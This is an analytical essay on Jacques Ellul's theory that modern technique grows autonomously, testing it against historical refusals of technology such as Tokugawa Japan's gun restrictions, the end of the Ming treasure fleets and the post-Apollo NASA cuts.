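# Deliberate refusals of technology as tests of the theory of self-augmenting technique

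## What does the theory of self-augmenting technique claim?

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist, historian of law and lay theologian who argued that modern societies no longer steer their own technology. He held that methods of every kind improve, combine and spread through the work of millions of people, none of whom directs the overall process. He called this growth "self-augmentation". He also held that people adopt a more efficient method more or less automatically once it exists, which he called "automatism". Both ideas bear on whether a society that is able to build something can decide to go without it.

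The sociologist Frank Elwell, in *Technique and Control* (2026), traces the theory back to Ellul's reading of Marx as a law student in 1930. Ellul kept Marx's interest in the force that drives a historical period but came to doubt that the force was still capital. Soviet and capitalist economies seemed to him to have much the same aim, more industry whatever the consequences, and a friend, the geographer Bernard Charbonneau, had already suggested to him that technology was the common factor. After the Vichy government dismissed him from his lectureship in 1940, Ellul farmed and worked for the Resistance, and he returned to university teaching after the war. In 1947 he gave up national politics, having concluded that political action could not change society. From 1968 he nonetheless campaigned with the environmental movement, among other things against the spread of nuclear power stations,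 even though his theory held that technology is adopted automatically.

Three of Ellul's fifty-odd books are relevant to the theory. He set it out in *The Technological Society* (1954), which attracted little attention in France. The book reached English readers in 1964, after Aldous Huxley recommended it to an American research centre. *The Technological System* (1977, English 1980) restates the argument to take account of computers and treats techniques as parts of one connected system. *The Technological Bluff* (English 1990) attacks the promises people make about new technology.

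### What Ellul meant by technique

By "technique" Ellul meant all the methods, in every field of activity, that people have arrived at by reasoning and that are the most efficient for their time. Machines are only one part of it. His examples range from shaving to the Normandy landings. Most people shave the way they happened to learn, but someone could time the strokes, compare blades and soaps, and settle on the routine that gives the closest shave in the fewest minutes. That routine, rather than the razor, would be a technique in Ellul's sense, because someone compared the possible means by their results and kept the best one.

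People have always had methods, but Ellul thought it was new to search deliberately for the "one best means" in every field, including fields that used to rely on habit, taste or luck. Technique in his sense includes army supply systems, advertising campaigns, teaching methods and filing systems.

The English word "technology" doesn't convey most of this, and *Technique and Control* attributes basic misunderstandings of Ellul to that translation. The English version of his 1977 book uses "technology" throughout for the same broad idea. The breadth of the definition makes the theory harder to test than it looks. A government can ban a machine and still govern by technique, including any calculation of costs and risks that led to the ban.

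### How technique grows

Ellul started from the observation that people in nearly every trade look for small improvements. Factories put up suggestion boxes. Thousands of teachers adjust their lessons, and after some years the school system has changed with hardly anyone noticing. The steam engine came from a long series of small changes made by many people. Ellul thought that once enough of these changes have accumulated, almost any competent person who works on the next problem will solve it, and the famous inventor is just the person who happened to be working on it at the time.

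Ellul's best evidence is simultaneous discovery. He noted that by 1939 atomic research had reached almost the same point in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France. This is decent evidence that no individual scientist was indispensable, but much weaker evidence that no government was. Ellul granted that state action was the deciding factor in how atomic research went on from there.

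Small improvements alone would add up to steady growth, but Ellul expected faster growth because techniques also combine. The internal-combustion engine made both the car and the submarine possible. During the Second World War, analysts developed "operational research", a set of mathematical methods for military decisions, and others soon saw that the methods could be used for almost any decision. In Ellul's account, modern propaganda came from combining communications equipment with psychology, salesmanship and authoritarian government. Nobody had to plan this combination, because once the fields existed, people working in one could take what they needed from the others.

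Technique also grows through the problems it causes. Ellul's example begins with the waste-disposal unit, the grinder under a kitchen sink that saves a little housework by letting a household wash its scraps down the drain. When enough households do this, they unintentionally pollute the rivers. Towns want to drink from the rivers, so engineers have to find a way to purify them. Bacteria will break down the organic matter, but only with a lot of oxygen, so someone then has to work out how to put oxygen into a river.

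Ellul's argument depends heavily on the words "have to". At any point in this story, a town could have told its residents to take the grinders out. Nothing in chemistry or engineering rules that out, so Ellul's chain holds only if people do not seriously consider it. *Technique and Control* openly states the missing premise that organisations rarely consider abandoning or restricting a harmful technology and instead reach for another technical fix. That may well be true, but it is a claim about human behaviour that can be checked. Ellul later gave stronger examples, in which giving up a technology would reduce harvests. Once insects have adapted to pesticides, farmers are worse off if they stop spraying, and the high-yielding wheat and rice of the Green Revolution need chemical fertiliser.

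### The two laws

Ellul condensed his account of growth into two laws. The first is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation. The second is that it tends to grow geometrically, by multiplying rather than by adding the same amount each time.

Ellul called technical progress irreversible not only because inventions are hard to forget, but also because each one prompts others in other fields. The process as a whole therefore neither stops nor reverses unless the entire society collapses, in which case its successors lose some of the procedures. He made this claim about techniques taken together, and allowed that a single one may stall. He compared the process to counting, where one can always add 1 to the last number reached. The comparison shows that counting can always continue, but not that anyone has to continue it.

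Ellul thought technique grows geometrically because techniques combine, and the more of them there are, the more ways there are to join them. He argued this in words, but it can be illustrated with numbers. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2) and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of techniques more than quadruples the number of pairs.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the stock, which is slower than geometric growth. The acceleration comes mainly from adding useful results to the stock, where they can be combined in turn. Suppose that one new pair in ten yields a useful technique. Rounding down at every step, ten techniques become 14, then 18, 24, 36 and 71. The last round adds 35 techniques, almost as many as the 36 that existed before it.

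The one-in-ten figure is invented for the example, and the conclusion depends on it. If useful pairs become rarer or harder to test as the stock grows, the same reasoning leads to slow growth or none. Ellul himself wrote that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half, roughly a 33,000-fold increase. But this measures effort, not technical progress, and a much larger workforce might be making smaller advances.

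Ellul had good reason to disagree with the writers of his day who expected progress to run out. The American critic Lewis Mumford had suggested that the age of mechanical progress was nearly over. Ellul replied that radar, self-correcting machinery and the splitting of the atom had all appeared in the fifteen years since. He also thought nobody could predict which field would advance next, because growth is uneven and techniques in one field often remove obstacles in another.

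### Automatism, or the choice that is no choice

Self-augmentation is a claim about where new methods come from, and automatism is a separate claim about what people do with them. A society could invent constantly but adopt few of its inventions, or invent nothing and always choose the best tool available.

Ellul explained automatism with arithmetic. Nobody chooses whether 4 is greater than 3. Likewise, once engineers have measured two methods and found that one gives better results, the person who "decides" between them only reads off the answer, which a machine could do as well. He wrote that a surgical operation that has become possible is not an object of choice either.

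Ellul went much further, claiming that everything technical gets used as soon as it is available, for good or ill. He called this the principal law of the age. He liked a remark that the French politician Jacques Soustelle made about the atomic bomb in 1960: "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Elwell's *Technique and Control* adds the current example of people working on general artificial intelligence who repeatedly assert that it cannot be stopped or even slowed.

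Ellul's example of 3 and 4 does not support this conclusion. It applies to choosing a method when people already agree on the job and on how to measure success. It does not settle whether to do the job at all. For example, military measures can establish which of two bombs is better, but not whether a country should have one.

The larger claim depends mostly on competitive pressure. A group that refuses what its rivals adopt stands to lose wealth, power or security. Ellul described a dilemma in which a person or country can either keep to traditional or moral means and lose to opponents who use technical ones, or adopt the technical means and win without having had a real choice. The argument is serious but conditional, since it applies only where there are rivals and where the refused method would give them an edge.

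Ellul conceded that the early stages of a technology leave some room for choice between methods. France and Britain first built reactors to run on natural uranium, while the Americans used enriched uranium. According to Ellul, trial and expense finally forced everyone to admit that only enriched uranium was usable. But Canada has generated electricity from natural uranium since the 1960s, so at least one country continued for decades to use a method that, by his account, should have been eliminated.

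### What "autonomous" means

Ellul also called technique "autonomous", and his wording makes this claim easy to misread. He wrote of technique as a blind force that follows its own course and tolerates no judgement from outside. Taken literally, that sounds as if machines have a will of their own.

Ellul denied meaning this. By autonomy he meant that technical work is judged by technical standards, and that moral, political and economic considerations no longer direct it from outside. In 1977 he defined self-augmentation by saying that things happen as if the system grew by an inner force, without decisive human intervention, although human beings do all the work. He compared it to a market, which nobody sets out to create. A market forms because many people want to buy and sell for their own reasons, but once it exists, it has regularities that no buyer or seller controls. A baker who finds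 flour too expensive, for example, cannot simply decide on a lower price. The institutions that regulate the market come later. Ellul gave research budgets and science ministries the same place in his theory, since people set them up to serve a growth that was already under way.

The comparison explains how a process can have a direction even though no one directs it, but it does not show that no one can stop the process. Most countries ban the sale of kidneys, for example, even though no one designed that trade. To argue that an undirected process is also unstoppable, Ellul must either return to competitive pressure or rely on his further claim that the officials and voters who might stop it have grown up with technical habits of thought and would not want to.

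The growth may also be more directed than the theory claims. *Technique and Control*, a generally sympathetic account, says that Ellul plays down the push from governments and firms. The American military paid for an early electronic computer because it needed artillery calculations, and later for the network that became the internet. If particular organisations with particular aims provide much of the push, they could, at least sometimes, withdraw it.

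### Why refusals are the test

Ellul and critics who believe that people freely choose their tools disagree about how often people refuse a method that works and would benefit them. Ellul has to hold that such refusals hardly ever happen in modern societies, unlike in those before the eighteenth century. On the free-choice view, they need no special explanation. The growth of technology can't be used to tell which view is right, because both predict it. People who choose freely would also mostly choose useful tools, and their inventions would build on each other and rarely disappear.

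Ellul more or less accepted that refusals could test his theory. In the foreword to the American edition, he wrote that his forecast would fail if enough people saw the threat and asserted their freedom against it, and he later mentioned the abandoned American supersonic airliner as a very rare case of refusal. A single lasting refusal would contradict the strongest form of automatism, the rule that whatever is available gets used. Self-augmentation is harder to refute, because people can reject one method while the number of other methods keeps growing.

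## What would count as a genuine counterexample?

Ellul made at least three versions of his claim about refusals, which differ in strength. A fact that refutes one version may not refute the others.

Ellul's strongest version of the claim is in the chapter on automatism in *The Technological System* (1980). There he endorsed "without exception" a line that he put in quotation marks but did not attribute to anyone: "At no time does man forgo using a technological apparatus." Any case, however unimportant, in which someone had a usable device and deliberately turned it down refutes this.

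Shortly afterwards Ellul wrote only that such renunciation is "very rare", with the American supersonic airliner as his exception. One case can't refute a claim about rarity. Someone would have to count how often people turn down workable technologies, and it is hard to see what sources they could use. Projects that officials stop at the planning stage leave few traces, and people remember the famous refusals. A handful of well-known cases can show that refusal is possible, and perhaps what makes it possible, but not how common it is.

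The third version is the first of Ellul's two laws, under which technical progress stops or retreats only when a whole society collapses. A counterexample would be a society that stays intact while its techniques, taken together, stop advancing, so a cancelled aircraft would not be enough. Ellul said that he based this law on the whole of history, but he also held that modern technique has almost nothing in common with the technique of earlier periods. If he was right about that, most of history is poor evidence for the law.

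Ellul was also unclear about what counts as a refusal. Earlier in the chapter that mentions the supersonic passenger plane, he described a long-range supersonic aircraft with variable-geometry wings, which the Americans dropped after spending millions of dollars. He used it to illustrate automatism, in which trial and error eliminates the options that don't work. He therefore treated giving up a supersonic aircraft as both an example of automatism and a rare exception to it, without saying how to tell the two apart.

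### Three ways to explain a refusal away

Ellul's books contain three replies to anyone who offers a refusal as a counterexample. Each is reasonable up to a point.

The efficiency reply comes from *The Technological Society*. Ellul wrote that people appear to be choosing when they abandon a method that is excellent from one point of view, but they abandon it only because they have found it less efficient from another. His examples were firms that concentrated production in huge plants and then tried to spread it out again, and firms that gave up the highest rate of output for a steadier one.

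This reply rightly excludes technical and commercial failures. *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* (Hanks and Hanks, 2015), a sympathetic account of Ellul, mentions the Apple Newton (an early handheld computer), the Betamax video format and quadraphonic sound. These failed because they didn't sell well enough, not because anyone resisted them on principle.

Appealing to "another point of view" becomes a problem when any point of view is allowed. Ellul wrote that trees are more and more necessary for good health, but that when they compete with the speed of cars, speed wins without any deliberation. French road-builders were indeed felling huge numbers of trees. Had they spared them, a defender of the theory could have said that felling them was inefficient from the point of view of public health. If the theory can explain both outcomes, neither is evidence for or against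 it.

The whole-system reply is Ellul's own proviso that his two laws hold for techniques taken together, not for any particular one. In the later book he went a little further, saying that a particular technology can obviously be stopped "for a certain period". Hanks and Hanks use a version of this reply against the objection that the American environmental movement won a new federal agency and laws on clean air and water. They answer that the course of any particular technology is contingent, but only within a larger tendency.

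A country that bans one pesticide while doubling its use of the others has not changed direction, so refusing a single technology need not count against the theory. But technology as a whole is made up of particular technologies, and a defender who dismisses each refusal as "only one technology" could dismiss any number of them. At some point the refusals must together count as a counterexample, and neither Ellul nor Hanks and Hanks say how many that would take.

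The displacement reply is Ellul's answer to Louis Leprince-Ringuet, a French physicist who worried in 1972 about cuts to space and nuclear research and asked what would become of the technical capacity they had freed. Ellul told him to "have no fear", because when growth halts in one field, it resumes after a delay in another. He also quoted a remark that if there is not enough work in car manufacturing, "we can take care of that by going to the moon".

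A country that bans the manufacture of a product and then imports it has not given the product up, and defenders who make the displacement reply are right to exclude such cases. But in a growing economy some field is always expanding, so a defender can point to one and say that the effort went there. Ellul also put no limit on the delay, so if nothing has grown in place of the halted field after twenty years, a defender can say that the delay isn't over.

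Anyone who gives the whole-system or displacement reply concedes that people stopped a particular technology. These replies may still defend self-augmentation, but they can't defend the rule that people never forgo anything usable. Only the efficiency reply defends that rule, on the grounds that no one made a real choice.

### Winner on choice and limits

The American political theorist Langdon Winner, who disagreed with Ellul on some points, complained in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that critics often "refute" Ellul with points he never denied. Ellul knew, for example, that US science policy funds some research and not other research, but he claimed that such choices are insignificant compared with the whole.

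Winner's own position was milder. He offered to agree with any reader who sent him a list of truly voluntary technological changes, and claimed only that important kinds of change do not fit the idea of choice. Even the clearest refusal could not refute that claim. His view is easier to defend than Ellul's, but it predicts less.

Winner made Ellul's theory easier to test by restating self-augmentation as a conditional claim. He argued that technique is assured of rapid growth if three conditions hold: people everywhere are willing to seek and use new techniques, every technical field has an organised system for producing them, and there are existing techniques to combine and modify. The second and third are hard to dispute in an industrial country. The first is a claim about what people want, so a refusal is direct evidence against it. Even a few refusals would show that the willingness is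 not universal, though they would not stop the growth.

Winner was nearly as gloomy as Ellul about limiting technology. He wrote that any slowdown or moratorium on research was unthinkable at the time, and noted that biologists paused some DNA experiments in the mid-1970s only briefly. He granted that people can always choose in some sense, but saw little value in the freedom only to choose the next step in technical expansion. Refusals matter to this argument because they are choices not to take that step.

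Winner also came close to saying that no case could test the theory. He objected that writers who describe technology as evolving by itself start from categories that have no place for free human agents, and then report that such agents hardly matter. He asked whether Ellul had done the same. If so, cases would be useless as tests, because Ellul could treat every decision, including a decision to stop, as a detail of a process he had already assumed to run without decisions.

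Winner answered by looking for people who had felt the compulsion themselves. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, recalling the news of Hiroshima, held that individual discoverers are replaceable, since someone else would have found the same thing a little later. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), wrote in 1947 that suppressing the new field would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. This testimony shows only that able people believed refusal was futile. That belief may help make refusal futile if it stops people from trying.

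Winner suggested a better test later in the book. Someone could work out how much of the American federal budget, or of consumer spending, serves purposes society chose and how much serves needs that large technical systems generated for themselves. He said running this test was not his purpose.

### Five criteria

A fair test should keep the reasonable part of each reply and refuse the rest. The five criteria below are an attempt at that.

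The refused technology must have been workable, because people who turn down something that would never have worked have given up nothing. The best evidence is a working prototype or a rival who built the technology. For early research there may be neither, and then we can ask only that competent specialists expected it to work at the time and that somebody was willing to fund it. Workability is therefore hardest to show when people stopped a technology before anyone built it, even though that may be the most effective kind of refusal.

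*The technology would have benefited the refuser.* A landlocked country's lack of submarines doesn't count, because it has little use for them. The benefit has to go to the people who made the decision, or to those they answered to, because automatism is a claim about what people do when a better method is within their reach. Forecasts from before the decision are useful evidence, and so are the gains of similar groups that adopted the technology. What the refusers said afterwards is weaker evidence, because they have a motive to belittle what they gave up.

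*The reason was not efficiency.* This criterion accepts the efficiency reply but requires efficiency to be defined in advance. Hanks and Hanks describe greater efficiency as doing the same as before with less labour, materials, energy or time. By that definition, rejecting a machine because it breaks down is an efficiency decision, but rejecting it because it would split up the community is not. Cases in between, such as rejecting a machine for fear of accidents, are harder to classify because they depend on how broadly "efficiency" is interpreted.

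The safest test also excludes refusals made for commercial reasons, although Ellul himself was less strict. He reported that firms bought up patents to keep new machines out of use, and that in 1933 someone bought and destroyed machines already running in England's largest glass factory. He presented this as capitalism holding technique back for another end, so he distinguished profit from technical efficiency. Counting such cases as refusals would make counterexamples easy to find, but few people would find them convincing.

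A group's later behaviour is often better evidence of why it refused a technology than its minutes, speeches and votes, because people give respectable reasons in public. If the technology becomes much cheaper and the group still refuses it, cost was probably not the reason.

*The refusal lasted under temptation.* Ellul allowed for temporary stops, so a short pause doesn't contradict his theory. Length alone isn't enough either, since a refusal can last indefinitely if nobody has a reason to reconsider it. The refuser has to hold out when a rival adopts the technology, when a crisis makes it attractive, or when a new generation takes over. Japan, according to Hanks and Hanks, suppressed firearms while it was isolated and started making them again in the nineteenth century, when foreign powers appeared to threaten it. No specific number of years is a natural cut-off, but a generation seems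 a sensible minimum, because by then most of the people who made the original decision have left office. Judging a case requires a dated list of the temptations and how the refuser responded to each.

*The effort did not simply move elsewhere.* A defender of the theory can fairly reply that the effort was displaced, but must show that the same engineers, money or customers turned up in another place or under another name. General growth elsewhere in the economy is not enough, and neither is the fact that the refusers did something else instead, because everyone who gives something up does that. A family that gives up its car and walks has not displaced its driving, whereas a family that sells the car and takes taxis everywhere has displaced some of it. For whole countries, the evidence would be budgets, employment records and trade figures.

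Few cases will clearly meet all five criteria. A case that meets four and is doubtful on the fifth is still informative, and the doubtful criterion suggests where to look for more evidence.

### Three levels

The whole-system reply concerns how much a refusal proves, not whether it is genuine, so none of the five criteria addresses it. A refusal can count as a counterexample at three levels.

At the lowest level, people refuse a single technology, such as a particular aircraft. Whatever happens in the rest of the economy, one such refusal refutes the rule that people never forgo a usable device.

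Closing a whole field, such as all supersonic passenger flight or all nuclear electricity in a country, is a bigger step. Ellul expected blocked fields to open again because progress in other fields eventually supplies a way round the obstacle. He had technical obstacles in mind, but if he was right that human decisions have almost no influence, political obstacles should not last long either. If a field stays closed for decades while advances in neighbouring fields make it easier to reopen, that is evidence against his claim about human decisions as well as against the word "never".

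At the highest level, a society changes the direction of its whole technical system. It might halt or reverse its techniques in most fields without collapsing, which would refute the first law. Or it might let them grow but regularly choose among them by standards other than efficiency, which would refute the claim that technique is autonomous, but not the first law. The whole-system reply is relevant to claims at this level, but it does not rebut the narrower claim that people refused one technology.

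### A worked example: NASA after Apollo

Ellul discussed one possible counterexample himself. In February 1970, a few months after the first Moon landing, NASA met what he called a political "slam on the brakes." Ellul observed that the *Post Apollo Program*, a planning document for what NASA might do next, then reopened every question except whether to carry on, and he took this as a sign of self-augmentation.

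The technology was workable beyond any doubt, since astronauts had already walked on the Moon.

The benefit is less clear. More landings would have brought more science and some prestige, but the United States had already beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon. Doubts were also growing about the value of research in general. Ellul noted that Britain spent 2.5 per cent of its national product on research and development, while its income per head rose by only 2.2 per cent a year in the 1960s. Japan spent 1.5 per cent and led the world in growth.

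The case fails the third criterion. According to Ellul, the Americans began to limit research spending when they realised that technical growth did not necessarily bring economic growth, which is a judgement about value for money. Apollo had also achieved its goal, so ending it was not a refusal.

Whether the case meets the test of duration depends on what exactly the Americans gave up. Nobody landed on the Moon for more than fifty years after 1972, which is a long time, but for most of that period no rival was close to landing there, so the temptation to return was weak. If the test is about human space flight in general, there was hardly a refusal, because NASA went on to build and fly the space shuttle.

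That leaves displacement, which Ellul relied on. Winner supports him to some extent. He listed the projects that NASA proposed after the landings, including the shuttle, a new type of short-take-off aircraft, missions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies on asteroids. He wrote that the argument for every project was that the aerospace "team" must not be broken up. This is good evidence that a large organisation will look for new work when its old work is done, but not that the effort moved to new projects. A proposal is a request for money that Congress can turn down, and some of these projects, such as the asteroid colonies, have never been built.

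Ellul's figures do not settle the matter. He reported that research and development rose from 2.4 per cent of the federal budget in 1948 to 12.6 per cent in 1965, and that funding then stagnated and fell, even in absolute terms. But he also called 1971 a peak year, with national spending of 25 billion dollars. The fall may have been brief, or the first figures may cover only federal money and the second all national spending, but Ellul did not say. He added that American research was turning towards problems such as pollution, but he did not show that the people or the money came from the space programme. Checking this would require NASA's budgets adjusted for inflation, the later jobs of the engineers who left, and the contracts that the aerospace firms won in the following years.

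Cost and the completion of the project explain the cuts to NASA well enough, so the cuts are not a counterexample to the theory. They also give little support to the displacement reply, because Ellul's main evidence that the effort continued is a plan to continue it.

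## Could only pre-modern societies hold technique back?

Ellul thought that people could refuse a technique for most of history but lost that ability around the end of the eighteenth century. Earlier refusals are therefore weak tests of his theory, because they are consistent with it. They can still help to show why refusal was once possible, and so whether that reason has gone.

Ellul's claim could mean that only pre-modern societies *did* restrain technique, which is a statement about the historical record. It could also mean that only they *could*, because modern societies lack something that restraint requires, or that they could because they were isolated, with no rival near enough to take advantage of their restraint. Ellul plainly held the first two views. He put less weight on isolation, but part of his argument depends on it.

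### Ellul's traditional society

Ellul described four limits on technique that he thought every civilisation before the eighteenth century had in common.

In pre-modern societies, technique covered only a few areas of life, mainly production, war, hunting, consumption and magic, and even there people often cared more about other things. New England families who called a "bee", a gathering to do a job together, treated the work as a pretext for company. Medieval people cared about comfort, but to them it meant the proportions of a room, which could be complete with no furniture and little heating.

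Technical means were also limited. Craftsmen made up for crude tools with skill, and used their ingenuity to get more out of a tool rather than replace it. Roman jurists did the same with the law, using fictions and analogies to stretch a few legal forms before they would add a new one.

Techniques were also local, because each belonged to a whole culture and spread slowly. Sixteenth-century Swiss soldiers carried a great sword that came in at least nine forms, and nobody was comparing them to find the best. Ellul attributed the variety to the smiths' habits and taste.

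Choice was the last of the four, and in Ellul's argument it follows from the others. No method had spread everywhere and beaten the rest, so peoples bent on conquest could exist beside peoples who worked just enough to live and otherwise kept to themselves. A person could opt out as well. Under the Roman Empire a man could become a hermit or retire to the country, and Ellul thought the law could do little about it. (Some men, at least. Slaves could not, and late Roman law tied many tenant farmers to the land.)

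Ellul conflates two explanations here: people valued other things above efficiency, and nobody who put efficiency first was close enough to threaten them. If values held technique back, a modern group with strong enough values could still refuse it, but if distance did, values are not much help against a better-equipped neighbour.

### Greece, Rome and the medieval Church

The Greeks were Ellul's best example of a society whose values restrained technique. They developed science but hardly applied it, because they thought knowledge was for contemplation and distrusted technique as a form of brute force. He called their rejection of it "a deliberate, positive activity". But he also thought they were probably both unwilling and unable to apply their science, and only unwillingness is a refusal. His evidence that they were unwilling is mostly about philosophers, and we can't infer much about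 what potters and shipwrights wanted from Plato's contempt for applied work.

The historian M. I. Finley set out the standard academic version of the idea of ancient stagnation in a 1965 article. He argued that rich Greeks and Romans wanted land and social standing more than productivity, and that cheap labour gave them little reason to change. The watermill, for example, existed by the first century BC, but on Finley's reading of the texts people made little use of it for centuries. He also discussed Suetonius's story that an engineer offered the emperor Vespasian a cheap way to haul heavy columns up to the Capitol. Vespasian rewarded him but declined the device, saying that he had to feed the common people. Suetonius wrote this down about fifty years later, but if the story is true, it is a small but real case of a ruler refusing a technology to protect employment.

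Kevin Greene, an archaeologist, answered Finley in the same journal in 2000. Excavators had by then found watermills across much of the empire, along with improved presses, blown glass and large water-powered mining works. At Barbegal in southern France, sixteen waterwheels drove one complex of flour mills. Greene also thought Finley had looked for inventions like those of the Industrial Revolution and taken their absence for stagnation, when the spread of existing devices mattered more.

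Greene's evidence is also a problem for Ellul, who wrote that Roman tools and weapons stopped evolving after the second century AD. A third-century carving from Hierapolis, in modern Turkey, shows a water-powered stone saw with a crank and connecting rods. This does not make the Romans modern, since they did not search every field of life for the one best means, but the more inventions they adopted, the less restraint there is to explain.

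Ellul's account of medieval Christianity has a similar weakness. He wrote that society from the tenth to the fourteenth century showed "a total absence of the technical will". In his account, Christians asked whether any change in production or organisation was righteous, and did not accept it just because it was useful. He granted a few exceptions, such as the Cistercian monks who spread the watermill, but technical change seems to have been more common than that. Domesday Book, the survey of England that William the Conqueror ordered in 1085, records more than 5,000 mills, and by 1300 Europeans also had windmills, mechanical clocks and spectacles.

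The best evidence for Ellul's account would be a particular device that people gave up because the Church judged it unrighteous. The obvious candidate is the crossbow, which a Church council in 1139 forbade Christians to use against each other, but armies went on using it. Society had the values and an institution to announce them, but a prince who obeyed the ban would have faced others who still used the weapon.

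### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The most often cited case against technological inevitability is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers from 1603 to 1868. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made it famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, summarised his argument. Portuguese sailors brought two matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and half a century later the Japanese could land 40,000 gunners in Korea. From 1603, they began to give up the gun. Samurai who had spent their careers mastering the sword hated facing peasants who had quickly learned to shoot, and the government made gun-making a monopoly with a tiny output. Gun use dwindled until an American squadron under Commodore Perry arrived in 1853.

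An essay published by the Nippon Foundation lists three other reasons Perrin gave: the Japanese wanted to restore a code of ethics that guns had damaged, foreigners already thought Japan too strong to invade, and the Japanese despised a Western culture of guns, Christianity and commerce. Perrin meant the story to encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons, and in his afterword he disputed the theory that a technology, once developed, will inevitably be used.

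The restrictions were real, but they came in stages and had different targets. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified Japan before the Tokugawa, ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, including guns. The collectors mostly took blades. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) reproduces one list from Kaga province, with 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. In 1607 the shogunate made Nagahama the only authorised centre for making guns and powder. Its gunsmiths could not travel to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without telling the government in Edo (now Tokyo). Officials later paid them a stipend whether they made guns or not, so that they would not need unauthorised customers. From the middle of the century commoners needed gun licences, first around Edo and then, in the 1680s, across the country.

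Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's version since the 1980s. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their findings in English, and the counts are hard to reconcile with a gun-free country. Villagers in parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and warriors had 200. Peasants used them to hunt and to scare boar and deer from their crops. Galindo García cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation during the period, and reports that the gunsmiths of Sakai made 3,883 in 1653, fifty years after the Japanese had supposedly begun to give them up.

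The warriors kept their guns as well. Between 1608 and 1621, eight schools of marksmanship produced 72 scrolls on the subject, and from 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a ritual salvo. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a guide from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gun-making and then set up a hidden works in his territory.

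The Japanese did not give up the gun, but Perrin's claim holds up better if it is limited to gun design, because the historians' counts cover only ownership. MLIT notes that Japan did not develop flintlocks, percussion caps or breech-loading cartridges. Yet the Japanese had known of flintlocks since 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks remained gifts and objects of study. They would surely have been useful to hunters in wet woods, since they needed no burning cord.

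The rulers' interests explain the gun policy better than samurai pride, which can't be the main reason for any part of it, since samurai were studying marksmanship. The shoguns governed lords they had recently defeated, and a monopoly on new guns kept those lords weak. Enomoto adds that the rules for commoners were meant to distinguish warriors from everyone else and to limit private violence. But the shoguns could safely stop improving their own weapons only because they had no equal at home and, after the 1630s, no enemy abroad. The works at Sendai suggest that the lords obeyed the policy more than they believed in it.

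One kind of restraint did hold between armed opponents. Enomoto reports that villagers took guns to their protests but fired them only as signals, and that lords generally did not fire on villagers. The restraint was partly custom, since a lord who shot his own villagers risked losing his legitimacy with them. It also depended on the shogunate, which punished both sides. An order of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water.

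The freeze on design ended once foreign rivals came near. Some Japanese writers were already calling for foreign weapons in 1825, and after Perry's arrival the shogunate decided to rearm. By then it was too weak to rearm alone and had to let the lords rearm too. Lords from Satsuma and Chōshū led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868.

Watt objected in 1979 that a long peace in a feudal and closed country proves little about controlling technology in general. That objection has held up better than the book's thesis. Yet *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay on whether states could hold back AI, still lists "a 250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban" among its precedents. In fact, the shoguns licensed firearms and monopolized their manufacture. That may still be a useful precedent, but only for a government without serious rivals.

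### Chinese ships and Ottoman books

Writers often cite two other refusals alongside Japan's. Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven fleets to Southeast Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa, some with more than 27,000 men. Then the Ming emperors stopped sending them. The ships obviously worked, but their benefit to China is much less clear, because the fleets were expensive and existed to display the emperor's power and collect tribute. The scholar-officials who opposed them also disliked the court eunuchs who ran them. Meanwhile the Mongols threatened the northern frontier, and in 1449 they captured the emperor.

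The end of the voyages therefore looks much like the end of Apollo, a decision about value for money. China was also not isolated when it made this choice. It had a dangerous rival on land, so competition gave the government a reason to spend less on ships. The court was willing to adopt foreign technique when it needed it. When Portuguese ships arrived in the 1510s, Ming forces beat them in two battles and then copied their breech-loading cannon.

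The Ottoman ban on printing may never have existed. According to the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 on pain of death, and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. In a 2017 article, the historian Kathryn Schwartz found no surviving decree, only later European writers repeating one another. A decree may have been lost, but Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul within a generation of their arrival, and in 1588 Sultan Murad III protected European merchants who imported printed books in Arabic.

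Ottoman Muslims printed almost nothing in Arabic script until Ibrahim Müteferrika opened a press with the sultan's permission in the 1720s, and few people followed him before the nineteenth century. Copyists had a living to protect, many readers preferred handwritten books, and a script with joined letters needs a large and expensive set of type. Some of these reasons are values and some are costs, but nobody has shown that anyone weighed them and decided against printing, and without a decision there was no refusal. Isolation doesn't explain the delay either, since the Ottomans traded and fought with printing countries throughout. They adopted cannon early, but going without printing presses didn't expose a ruler to military defeat.

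### What Ellul thought had changed

According to Ellul, five conditions came together for the first time in the late eighteenth century. Europeans had been accumulating inventions since about the year 1000 without interruption by a catastrophe. The population was growing, which created needs and supplied workers. The economy was stable enough for research and flexible enough to absorb the results. Society had become "plastic", meaning little in it could resist being reshaped. And many people now consciously wished to exploit technique in every field, which Ellul called a clear technical intention.

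Ellul thought social plasticity was possibly the decisive condition. Religious taboos and the belief in a natural hierarchy lost their force as the groups that had supported people broke up. The French Revolution attacked guilds, communes, religious orders and the authority of fathers, while in England the enclosure of common land ruined the peasant village. A person with no guild or village to fall back on had to go where the work was. The technical intention came from self-interest, since states wanted power and the middle class wanted profit. Workers were still calling for the suppression of machinery in 1848, but they accepted it once Marx had persuaded them that the owners were at fault and once they began to share in the benefits.

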